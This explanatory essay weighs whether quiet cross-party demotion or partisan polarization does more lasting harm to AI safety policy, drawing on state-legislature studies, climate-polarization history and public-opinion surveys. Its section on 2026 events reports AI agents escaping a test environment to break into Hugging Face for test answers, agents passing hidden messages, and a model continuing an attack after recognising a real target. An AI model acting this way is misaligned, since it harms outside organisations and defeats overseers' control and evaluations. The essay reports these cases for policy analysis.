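# Cross-party retreat and partisan polarization: which does more lasting harm to AI safety policy

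## What the two kinds of retreat are, and what recovery would mean

AI safety policy covers the laws, public bodies and agreements through which governments try to limit harm from AI systems. The harms range from leaked personal data and biased hiring software to the possible use of AI to design a pathogen. Researchers have worked on the subject for decades, but it drew little mainstream political attention until 2023, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, a short survey of American and European policy. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and around that time governments began to set up institutes to test the most capable ("frontier") models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart has changed its name twice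 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The early enthusiasm did not last. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that countries would win the AI future by building, not by worrying about safety.

AI safety policy can weaken in two ways. In a quiet demotion, the main parties all lower the priority of safety, with little public dispute, and no party still presses for it. In partisan polarization, the parties take opposed positions on safety, so that support for it becomes a mark of party loyalty. People who want strong safety institutions disagree about which to fear more. Neither has to be permanent, so the useful comparison is of recoverability, meaning how fast, how fully and for how long a country can restore its safety institutions after they weaken.

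### Attention and disagreement

Salience is how much attention voters, media and politicians give an issue, whatever side they take. Disagreement is the distance between the parties' positions. Either can change without the other, but they are easy to confuse because the issues that get the most news coverage are often the ones parties fight over.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became American law in May 2025, had the First Lady's support, sponsors from both parties in the Senate, and little party conflict. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI deepfakes, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them once a victim asks. By contrast, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US federal standards agency, made a partisan change in March 2025 in a document that few voters will ever have seen. Its instructions to partner scientists dropped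 "AI safety" and "responsible AI" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias".

Crossing salience with disagreement gives four situations:

| | Parties agreed | Parties opposed |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Shared urgency: the parties want action and none gains by blocking it | Partisan polarization: a voter's party predicts the voter's view of safety |
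| **Low salience** | Quiet demotion: the parties let safety slide and nobody presses for it | Dormant dispute: party specialists disagree and few others notice |

The two retreats fill two of the four cells, and the other two are shared urgency and a dormant dispute. New institutions should be easiest to build under shared urgency. A dormant dispute may do little harm for years, but it leaves the parties with ready-made positions to adopt once the public starts paying attention.

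Low salience and agreement between the parties, the conditions that define the quiet-demotion cell, make a quiet demotion possible but don't guarantee one. Parties also agree, without much public interest, to keep funding weather forecasts, and nobody would call that a demotion. A demotion happens only when the parties agree to give an issue lower priority than before. Polarization, likewise, doesn't always do harm immediately. A party that has made safety its cause may expand safety policy while it governs, and the damage comes when the other side wins.

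By definition, polarization gives safety policy both a champion and an organised opponent, while a quiet demotion gives it neither. A champion is a party, or an organised group within one, that keeps pressing for safety policy and gains or loses by it. Much of the argument over which retreat is worse is about whether having the champion is worth having the opponent.

A whole country seldom fits into one category. The German Marshall Fund found that "AI safety" was an increasingly contentious term in the United States, and that the parts of it that touch on race and gender were even more contentious. But it found broad support in both parties for AI incident reporting, bans on intimate deepfakes, and state bills that would make frontier developers disclose their safety practices. Of the nine such bills it counted, Democrats had proposed four, Republicans four, and members of both parties one.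 The claim that the United States is polarized on AI safety is therefore too coarse to test unless one specifies the part of safety policy and the level of government.

### The shocks and incidents of 2026

Countries also move between cells, sometimes because of a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a policy problem. In AI, a focusing event is either a capability shock or an incident. A capability shock is sudden public evidence that AI systems can do something most policymakers thought was further off. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits. Either one raises salience and so moves a country up the table. Which column the country ends up in depends instead on whether some party sees an advantage in taking the other side.

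The first event of 2026 was a capability shock. On 7 April Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. These are a developer's claims about its own product, although Anthropic also reported that the maintainers had fixed the flaws it used as examples.

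The change in April was that a private company held something of obvious military and economic importance, and governments had no settled way of dealing with it. Nothing had gone wrong. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. It did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing several models for hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging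 Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI concluded that abilities previously shown only in tests now worked against real systems, which makes the breach a capability shock as well as an incident.

OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the breach as a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had requested that analysis and set its limits. It covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events fall in that week, but by OpenAI's own timeline the agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May, and the alert that exposed them did not come until 19 July.

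OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in the earliest cases in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with a testing contractor. The company therefore classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a failure to get a model to act as its makers intend. That classification is fair but incomplete. One of the three models recognised that its target was real and carried on, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

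Then the companies themselves began to ask for restraint. In July, employees of AI companies had already written in a statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced in full, that society might need "the option to buy time" and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

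Three days later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked companies to slow, rather than stop, the improvement of their most powerful models so that safety research and oversight could catch up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both of theirs. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) quotes Amodei's fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet.

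These calls bear on both columns of the table, although they were neither a shock nor an incident. It is harder for politicians to argue that safety rules are an attack on industry when the industry's leaders are asking for them. But NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House saw an attempt by large companies to protect their position and burden smaller rivals. A party that wants to oppose the rules can use that argument. The American Conservative, a magazine of the American right, covered Amodei's essay on the day it appeared (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*), as did the entertainment news site TheWrap (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). This coverage is evidence that the issue was salient, but not that the outlets' readers agree.

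Attention can also rise while government policy does not change. In September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. Members of the House of Lords proposed giving ministers a last-resort power to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems. The government publicly rejected that proposal, and the Cabinet Office told the BBC that the country cannot "simply turn AI off". Mondaq (2026), a legal briefings site, describes individual legislators disagreeing with ministers, and no division along party lines. Attention in Britain had risen, at least for a time, without a clear partisan split.

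### What there is to recover

Recoverability has three measures. Speed is the time from a focusing event until an institution can again do what it could before the retreat. Completeness is how much of what the institution lost comes back. Durability is how long the restored parts last. The real test of durability is the next tight budget or change of government after attention has faded.

The measures of recovery can conflict. A minister can restore a budget in a week, but the next minister can cut it just as quickly. An institution has a statutory footing when its existence, powers or duties rest on an act of the legislature, which ministers cannot repeal on their own. Passing such an act takes time, so a government that wants a durable recovery may have to accept a slow one.

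Whether a recovery is complete also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is what an institute had before the retreat, a government might reach full recovery by restoring the staff and budget of 2024. The same institute could still fall far short of what it needs to deal with models that can break into live systems. The pre-retreat baseline is better for comparing the two retreats because it isolates the losses each one caused, but a country can meet it and still be less safe than it was before the retreat.

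An institute can lose five kinds of thing, and they come back at different rates.

Legal powers let a public body act against a company that would rather not cooperate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for instance, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. An institute without such powers depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

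Money is the easiest of the five to restore, and testing needs a lot of it. Once their free credits ran out, Anthropic's Glasswing partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they fed into Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. An outside tester paying these prices for thousands of long runs would need a large budget even before hiring anyone.

Skilled staff take longer to replace. They have to build a test environment that models can't break out of, read the logs, and tell whether a model solved the problem or cheated to get the answer. The events of July suggest that the companies are short of this skill. An OpenAI team saw agents using the unauthorised message board in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what it meant.

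Access to unreleased models matters because the dangerous period can begin before release, as it did in July. It is also the item most governments control least. In April Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, on national security grounds that the department did not define. Such an order could shut out another country's testers regardless of the funding and powers their own parliament had given them. In September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators employee-like access, which is more than most outsiders have had but depends on the companies keeping their promises.

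The last item is a political sponsor, a minister or senior legislator who argues for the institute when the government settles budgets and powers. Sponsors change with reshuffles and elections. A champion, where there is one, has a reason to replace a sponsor who leaves.

Technical staff and political support have to be counted separately, as two hypothetical institutes show. Each starts with 200 staff and a minister who speaks up for it. The first loses its minister but keeps its staff. When a new model alarms the public, it produces a sound technical report within three weeks, but nobody in the cabinet asks for the power to act on it, and a year later the finance ministry trims the budget again. The second keeps its minister, but AI companies hire away all but 20 of its staff. The minister gets an act through parliament in four months, and the institute then spends two years looking for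 people who can use the new powers. The first institute recovers its technical work at once but little else, while the second is nearly useless in the emergency but in a stronger position five years later. A quiet demotion resembles the first case, because by definition it leaves nobody pressing for safety. Polarization does not fit the second case neatly, because a hostile government can remove both the staff and the minister.

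### One set of events, several countries

Britain, Australia and the United States can be compared because their governments could read the same disclosures on the same days. If one country had suffered a disaster and another had only read about a near miss, a difference in response might reflect the size of the event. Since the events were roughly the same for all three, the difference has to come from something about the countries.

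Almost any difference between the countries could explain why one recovered more than another. Suppose Britain and Australia restored more of their AI safety policy after quiet demotions than the United States did under partisan conflict. Party alignment might be the reason, but so might parliamentary government, which Britain and Australia have and the United States lacks. Another possible reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic are American, which gives Washington both more leverage over them and more to lose by using it. All of these factors divide the three countries in the same way, so better data on the same countries will not separate their effects. The same problem would arise if the United States had restored more.

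The events were also not quite the same for every country. AISI had already tested GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved in the July breach, and OpenAI cited AISI's finding that such models could increasingly sustain long, complex cyber operations. British officials therefore had some warning that others may have lacked. The countries also don't respond independently. The American order of June could change what a foreign institute was able to test, and a minister in London or Canberra may prefer to wait and see what Congress does. The events came so close together that a policy adopted in late September could be a response to any of them.

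Comparing each country with its own past can ease some of this difficulty. So can tracking the five items separately, since a single verdict of "recovered" could hide the fact that a government restored money but refused legal powers. Time is a harder limit, because only six months separate the announcement of Mythos Preview from early October 2026. That is long enough to measure the speed of recovery and get a first reading of its completeness, but too short to judge its durability. Evidence on durability has to come from policy fields whose shocks are decades old.

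## The case that partisan polarization is the greater danger

People who fear polarization more than cross-party retreat expect hostility to be harder to reverse than neglect. A minister who let a safety institute shrink through neglect can rebuild it after an incident without much embarrassment, because nobody promised to keep it small. If the minister's party had campaigned against the institute, rebuilding it would be a concession to the other side, and the party's own voters might punish the party for it.

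Many people who make this case work on AI risk and worry about dangers that might come only once. Suppose that one party supports safety institutions and the other dismantles them, and that each has an even chance of winning every election. Over three terms, the chance that the hostile party governs at least once is seven in eight. A solar subsidy that is in force half the time still does roughly half its good, but a safeguard against a single catastrophe does no good if the catastrophe comes while the hostile party governs.

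The online essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* makes the case with the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid that has a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She warns Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her audience starts to doubt that the asteroid is real and treats it as another political cause. The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since its supporters want governments to regulate some of the richest companies on Earth. It objects to "hobby politics", meaning advocates' public opinions on immigration, housing or the Middle East, which put off people who might otherwise listen. It calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium" that opponents will try to upset. It recommends that safety organisations stay formally nonpartisan, that their public figures keep quiet about other causes, and that advocates recruit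 allies on the left and the right.

Some readers disagreed. One argued that the left was already the natural home for people worried about AI, and that safety-minded people who avoided the left had ended up working for AI companies. The answer was that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, and that Republican support would matter whichever party won the next election.

The essay does not advise silence. When an issue has committed allies in both parties, both treat it as urgent, and almost everyone in the debate would prefer that to a retreat by one party or both. The essay is therefore better evidence that polarization is bad than that it is worse than both parties quietly giving the issue lower priority. That comparison depends on how polarization works and whether it can be reversed.

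### From a leader's signal to a reversed policy

Most voters have no settled view on how a government should test frontier models, and no time to form one. When a politician they trust takes a side, they can adopt that position. Political scientists call the politician's signal a party cue. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party identification had become a steadily better predictor of concern about the environment. People seemed to divide by party only as they learned about the issue and where party leaders stood.

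There are signs of the same pattern in AI. According to *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), supporters of the Democrats in the United States and of the Greens in Germany were more likely than other voters to favour four kinds of AI moderation, including measures for safety and against bias. Their views matched what their parties' leaders had been saying. But both studies are correlational. Polls taken ten years apart sample different people, so they can't show whether Republicans changed their minds about the environment or environmentalists stopped calling themselves Republicans.

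Once people hold a position out of loyalty, they start to judge evidence by it. UCSB Geography's *American Opinions about the Cause of Climate Change Based on Politics* describes experiments in which people rejected information that a problem existed if they disliked the likely solutions. Education doesn't necessarily help. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) analysed ten national Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 and found that more educated Democrats were more likely to accept the scientific consensus and to worry about global warming. Among Republicans, the effect of education was weaker or reversed.

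This step matters most for recoverability, because recovery after a focusing event depends on people agreeing about what happened. A report like METR and Redwood Research's on the Hugging Face breach can persuade a sceptical legislator in a country without party positions on AI safety, but in a polarized country half the legislature may dismiss it as lobbying without reading it.

Compromise then becomes harder. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025), Dean W. Ball warned that AI policy was "negatively polarizing", meaning that people chose positions out of dislike for whoever held the opposite one. Ball is not a natural ally of the safety movement, since he is sceptical of most AI regulation and, according to 80,000 Hours, was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan. He thought this polarization made productive compromise impossible and drew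 attention to a few famous fights while defenders of the status quo carried on unnoticed.

Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* shows the political risk of seeking a compromise. It proposes a deal between safety advocates and their opponents in which Congress would pass strict safety rules for frontier models in exchange for overriding some state AI laws. Leicht advised both sides to start talking in private. If safety advocates openly showed willingness to bargain and the deal then collapsed, their existing allies would punish them and their opponents would see the offer as weakness.

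But "impossible" is too strong. California passed its frontier transparency act in 2025, and Leicht says the camp that opposes regulation eventually accepted it without much concern. Ball himself considered it harmless and in many ways good. The camps he and Leicht describe also each include both Republicans and Democrats, so their disagreement could harden for years without making safety a partisan issue.

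If AI safety does become a partisan issue, elections start to undo policy. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again when Trump returned. A country can rejoin a treaty in weeks, but a testing institute that spends two years rehiring after each hostile government would be at full strength for only half of each friendly four-year term. Good candidates would also hesitate to join it.

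Polarization need not affect every part of an issue. Gun control has divided the American parties for decades, yet large majorities of both parties' voters support barring people under domestic violence restraining orders from buying guns. AI incident reporting could similarly keep bipartisan support even if licensing frontier models lost it.

### How agreement narrowed in American state legislatures

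In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) looked for the point at which AI bills turn partisan. They surveyed state legislators, then used votes, testimony and floor speeches to trace the history of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

The survey was emailed to 7,355 legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample and 54 percent of all legislators. Only the large differences in the results deserve much weight, because only about 43 Democrats answered and a single reply moves the Democratic figure by more than two percentage points. Legislators who answer an email about AI also probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

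Democrats and Republicans agreed that there was a problem. About 65 percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what government should do. Formal regulation had the support of 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of expanding the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. That gap is the most worrying result in the survey for safety institutes, because they provide this expertise. The size of the disagreement also varied by use. For police AI, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed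 the benefits, compared with 28 and 31 percent for self-driving cars.

The laws themselves ranged from unanimous to strictly partisan:

| Law | What it did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to public inspection the software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell job candidates, and get their consent, before AI reviewed their video interviews | Support from both parties |
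| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers that let AI alone choose whom to interview in person report candidates' race and ethnicity | A small block of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, and set interim rules for its use | Democrats and some Republicans in favour |

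Jacobson and her colleagues identify four triggers of partisan conflict, including how supporters define the problem. The Idaho bill first required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that the bias existed, and the bill narrowly cleared committee. After its Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and argued for transparency alone, both chambers passed the bill. In Illinois and Colorado, too, votes became more partisan when the debate centred on racial discrimination.

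The choice of policy tool can also trigger partisan division. Republicans in Illinois accepted a duty to notify candidates, but some thought a duty to report data, even without enforcement, was an unacceptable burden on small businesses. But the strength of the tool can't be the whole explanation, because Colorado's pause on facial recognition was much tougher than its insurance law and still won more Republican votes.

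The difference in Colorado may have come from who turned up, which is the study's third trigger. The insurance hearings were a familiar contest between ten insurance associations and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, with no academics. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. In Idaho, business even supported regulation. The trade association for bail insurers helped draft the bill because software that got more defendants released without bail threatened its members' income.

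The last trigger is the policy area the issue falls into. Areas such as criminal justice and education, which political scientists call "policy subsystems", have their own committees, lobbies and long-standing party positions. A bill that falls into one tends to get drawn into its existing disputes. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which tied it less closely to the old argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a friendlier area "subsystem shopping".

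The researchers give several reasons why agreement later narrowed. AI became associated with issues already identified with one party, and developers learned to coordinate their lobbying. Legislators also moved from transparency to stronger rules, which exposed an existing disagreement. Some Republicans may have supported mild rules because they expected them to prevent stricter ones, while some Democrats supported the same rules as a first step towards stricter ones. The researchers call this a "pseudo-consensus". If they are right, part of the early agreement on AI would not have survived a serious bill, however carefully advocates behaved.

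The study has obvious gaps as evidence that polarization does lasting harm. It covers only laws that passed, so it can't show how many AI bills party conflict has blocked. Its most partisan case became law despite Republican opposition. Its survey and cases end in 2022, before the Bletchley summit, and the evidence for later narrowing comes from other polls and events such as the renaming of the American safety institute. None of the laws dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

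Other surveys suggest that voters and local officials have not fully divided along party lines on AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republican officials were less supportive of regulation than Democrats in both 2022 and 2023. But support rose over that period, a majority of the Republicans favoured regulation by 2023, and there was some sign that the gap was shrinking. The officials also differed less about AI's effects than about what to do. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, political ideology did not predict support for regulating AI, but that result pools the countries and could hide a split in one of them. People who fear polarization see such findings as a reason to act early, while there is still agreement to protect.

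### The American split on climate change

People who consider polarization the greater danger cite climate change as their main cautionary example. In 1990, more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans said in the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults, that the country spent too little on the environment. Over the next two decades, Democratic support stayed roughly constant while Republican support fell dramatically.

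Since 1997, Gallup has asked Americans whether global warming will pose a serious threat to them or their way of life. The gap between the parties grew from about 15 points that year to more than 50 by 2021. In 2026, 68 percent of Democrats and 12 percent of Republicans said yes, a gap of 56 points. Pew found a gap of the same size on climate policy when it surveyed 3,524 adults in March 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted more federal climate policy, and Pew has never found a gap smaller than 51 points in ten years of asking.

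Meanwhile, the share of all Americans who expect warming to pose a serious threat rose from 25 percent in 1997 to 45 percent in 2026. Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026) reports that 44 percent worry "a great deal" about warming, the third-highest figure since 1989. But Democrats and independents drove the rise. The Miami Herald (2026) reported from the same poll that only 6 percent of Republicans worry that much about warming, although 38 percent worry a great deal about polluted drinking water. A movement can therefore gain supporters while it polarizes and still lose the ability to pass laws, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Leicht similarly argues that even if sympathetic Democrats do well in the 2026 midterm elections, an AI bill with only their support is unlikely to get through the Senate.

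In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Jeffrey Heninger draws lessons from this history for the AI safety movement and argues that the split was avoidable. Environmentalists allied themselves with Democrats such as Al Gore and did not court rising Republicans, some of whom would have been interested. They and their allies then lost fights over two badly designed measures, an energy tax in 1993 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which gave opponents something to rally against. Environmental groups also adopted their allies' positions on unrelated issues. Heninger's main advice is to make friends in both parties and to keep doing so after a split appears, because it can always get worse. He notes that in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism.

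### Whether AI would follow the same path

Heninger's account is weakest on causation. *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* objects that he rules out other explanations one at a time and then credits the one left over. He offers little evidence that Republicans were still open to an alliance or that the movement ignored them, and the review adds that environmentalists could hardly have created a Republican Al Gore. It argues instead that fossil fuel companies and environmentalists had irreconcilable interests, and that the fight broke out in the 1990s because politicians first proposed policies then that would cost the companies serious money. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, add that the split over warming was tied to a much broader polarization of American politics. On either account, a more tactful movement might have delayed the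 split without preventing it.

Many countries made progress on climate change despite political conflict, as critics of the analogy also point out, but most of them had far less conflict than the United States. A 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies asked people how willing they were to change how they live to reduce warming, and the gap between left and right was almost twice as large in the United States as in any other country. Seven countries, including Britain, France and Japan, had no significant gap, so their progress is not evidence that policy can survive polarization on the American scale. Some of the ten countries with a gap, such as Germany and Sweden, still built substantial climate policies, so policy seems able to survive a moderate divide. The United States passed its largest climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes, but the second Trump administration quickly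 reversed much of what Biden had done.

A more damaging objection is that organised industry did the harm and that party conflict was only the means. McCright (2009), in *Social Bases of Climate Change*, cites research showing that most prominent climate contrarians benefited substantially from ties to fossil fuel associations and conservative think tanks. Those who warn against polarization largely concede the point. Heninger calls the companies' choices "more blameworthy" than the environmentalists', and *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* describes industries spending decades and billions on making climate look like a left-wing cause. They differ from the critics over whether industry needed an opening. In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his research, Heninger argues that companies were able to ally with Republicans because environmentalists had neglected the party.

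The international comparison can't settle this. France, Japan and South Korea have no significant divide, but they also produce very little oil or gas, so they fit the industry explanation and Heninger's equally well. Britain is a better case for him, because it avoided a large divide despite decades of North Sea production.

AI companies are also less united than oil companies were. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for restraint or mandatory rules in September 2026. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had earlier joined the investment firm a16z in backing Leading the Future, a political fund with an initial $100 million to spend on elections. Leicht, who wrote before the incidents of 2026, expected the fund to target safety advocates. It would hardly need to run advertisements, because its staff could call congressional offices, mention the money, and list the groups that members should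 avoid meeting.

He thought the threat would work because few voters cared about frontier safety. On issues voters do care about, such as jobs or child safety, he expected money to achieve much less. If he is right, this kind of industry opposition does not need a hostile party and works best when the public isn't paying attention.

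## The case that cross-party silence is the greater danger

Leicht suggests that companies get their way most easily when few people are watching. If so, a retreat that nobody notices may be the more dangerous kind. An institute with political opponents usually has defenders too, and they have a reason to complain when its budget falls. If the institute is quietly demoted instead, its budget can fall for years without anyone in parliament asking why.

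Few people make this argument directly about AI, and those who do mostly make it in online discussions of AI safety. Some say it is a mistake to try to avoid polarization, because a partisan fight brings half the population to the cause, and news in the following year may then be enough for it to win. Critics usually reply that the support of half the population is enough to make safety researchers feel important but not enough to pass the laws they want. Others argue that safety rules need a public willing to defend them, because money tends to decide policy fights that get little public attention, while votes tend to decide those that get a lot. A person can accept this argument for more public attention and still hope to avoid a party split.

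These exchanges are short, so a fuller case has to draw on political science about other subjects, some of it more than sixty years old. Applying that work to AI institutes is an inference.

### Disputes that never reach a decision

In his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, Schattschneider (1957) argued that a society contains billions of potential conflicts but only a few become significant. One of the surest ways to stop a conflict from growing is to give it no arena, or create no public agency with power to act on it. He also thought that the outcome of a dispute depends on who takes part. If Harry joins a quarrel between Tom and Dick, the balance changes whatever he does, so whoever is winning in private has a reason to keep Harry out.

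Suppose an AI developer gives a testing institute two days with a new model when the institute asked for three weeks. If the institute had a legal right of access, it could take the developer to court, and journalists could report the case. An institute that depends on goodwill has to settle privately with a company whose cooperation it will need again next year. Testing gets weaker without any minister or legislator deciding that it should.

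Schattschneider also thought the greatest danger to any cause was a bigger, unrelated conflict that drew public attention away from it, rather than a direct attack by its opponents. Opponents who attack AI safety policy at least keep it in the news, while a recession or a war does not. But Schattschneider presented these ideas as a way of looking at politics that he said could not be proved, and he offered examples rather than data.

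*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) developed the idea, using "nondecision-making" for the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. The British government made an ordinary decision not to act when it rejected the proposed shutdown power in September, whereas nondecision-making would have kept the proposal from coming up for a decision.

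Their example comes from a study of a small American town. The school administrators had grievances but kept them to themselves because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. As a result, the town never had to refuse their complaints.

Bachrach and Baratz also discuss what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills it will like may see them all pass, but that doesn't mean he has power over Congress. Similarly, if an institute's director needs £50 million, expects the finance ministry to refuse, and asks for £20 million instead, the public record will show that the ministry met the request in full.

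Bachrach and Baratz argued that although nobody can observe an event that didn't happen, researchers can still observe the unmet grievance and the rules and habits that hold it back. Anyone who claims that silence is suppressing AI safety policy therefore has to show that people want more such policy than they are getting.

### Public demand for rules

The best evidence of unmet demand is a survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Each national sample had at least 2,000 people and matched the population by age, gender and education. On a seven-point scale, average support was strong in every country and highest in China, Britain and the United States.

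It is easy to agree when asked a general question like that, so the survey also included an experiment in which respondents had to choose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to pick a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the gap on either of the other two choices, and the preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. The researchers concluded that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation and market-led governance, was the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans.

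They also found that people with high incomes, a lot of education, and managerial or professional jobs still preferred safety, but less strongly than everyone else. Most ministers, senior officials and lobbyists belong to this group, which may help explain why governments feel less pressure to act than the averages suggest.

In one British poll, 89 percent of people wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and only 15 percent thought there was already enough regulation. Yet ministers have not introduced a bill on frontier AI.

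None of these figures measures how important AI is to voters compared with other issues. A voter can want an AI regulator and still choose a party because of taxes or hospitals. The experiment also dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and war, not the testing of frontier models. The polls show that the public would accept stricter rules, but not that a party would lose an election for failing to introduce them.

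### Why large parties can stay silent

A party can support a new issue, oppose it or ignore it. In *Competition Between Unequals*, Meguid (2005) argued that large parties use all three responses to control how important an issue seems to voters and which party they associate with it. She found that the large parties' behaviour explained the vote for green and radical right parties in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000 better than electoral institutions or social conditions did.

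According to a reader's summary of Meguid's article (2021), most large parties began by ignoring the new issue and changed course only after at least one serious electoral challenge. The later and more confused their response, the more likely the new party was to build a base that stayed loyal whatever the large parties did next.

No party campaigns on AI safety the way the Greens campaign on the environment, so large parties can ignore it without losing many votes. If the opposition never asks about the testing institute, the minister never has to prepare an answer, and the people who write the next manifesto have no reason to mention it. The institute can then become a lower priority when ministers settle their budgets, even if nobody opposes it.

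Meguid's argument also suggests why some advocates might welcome an opponent, since a party that attacks an issue tells voters that it matters. But Meguid studied how many votes new parties won, not what governments then did. Her evidence also comes from Western Europe, where new parties could win seats more easily than in the United States.

### Business influence when attention is low

When parties and voters ignore an issue, somebody still has to write the rules. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) studied the rules on who can take control of companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters care about these rules, and managers got to make them, through superior lobbying and because legislators deferred to them. The book's final chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, states the main finding as "business power goes down as political salience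 goes up".

Culpepper thought that lobbying capacity and deference mattered more than campaign donations. If he is right, people who worry about Leading the Future's $100 million may be focusing on the wrong source of influence. Even if the fund spent nothing, legislators would still need someone to explain what a test result means, and the people best able to do so work for AI companies. Suppose an institute publishes a draft testing standard and asks for comments. Three developers send detailed objections from their engineers, and hardly anyone else replies. The final version then only recommends a test that the draft had required, without any politician having to take the companies' side.

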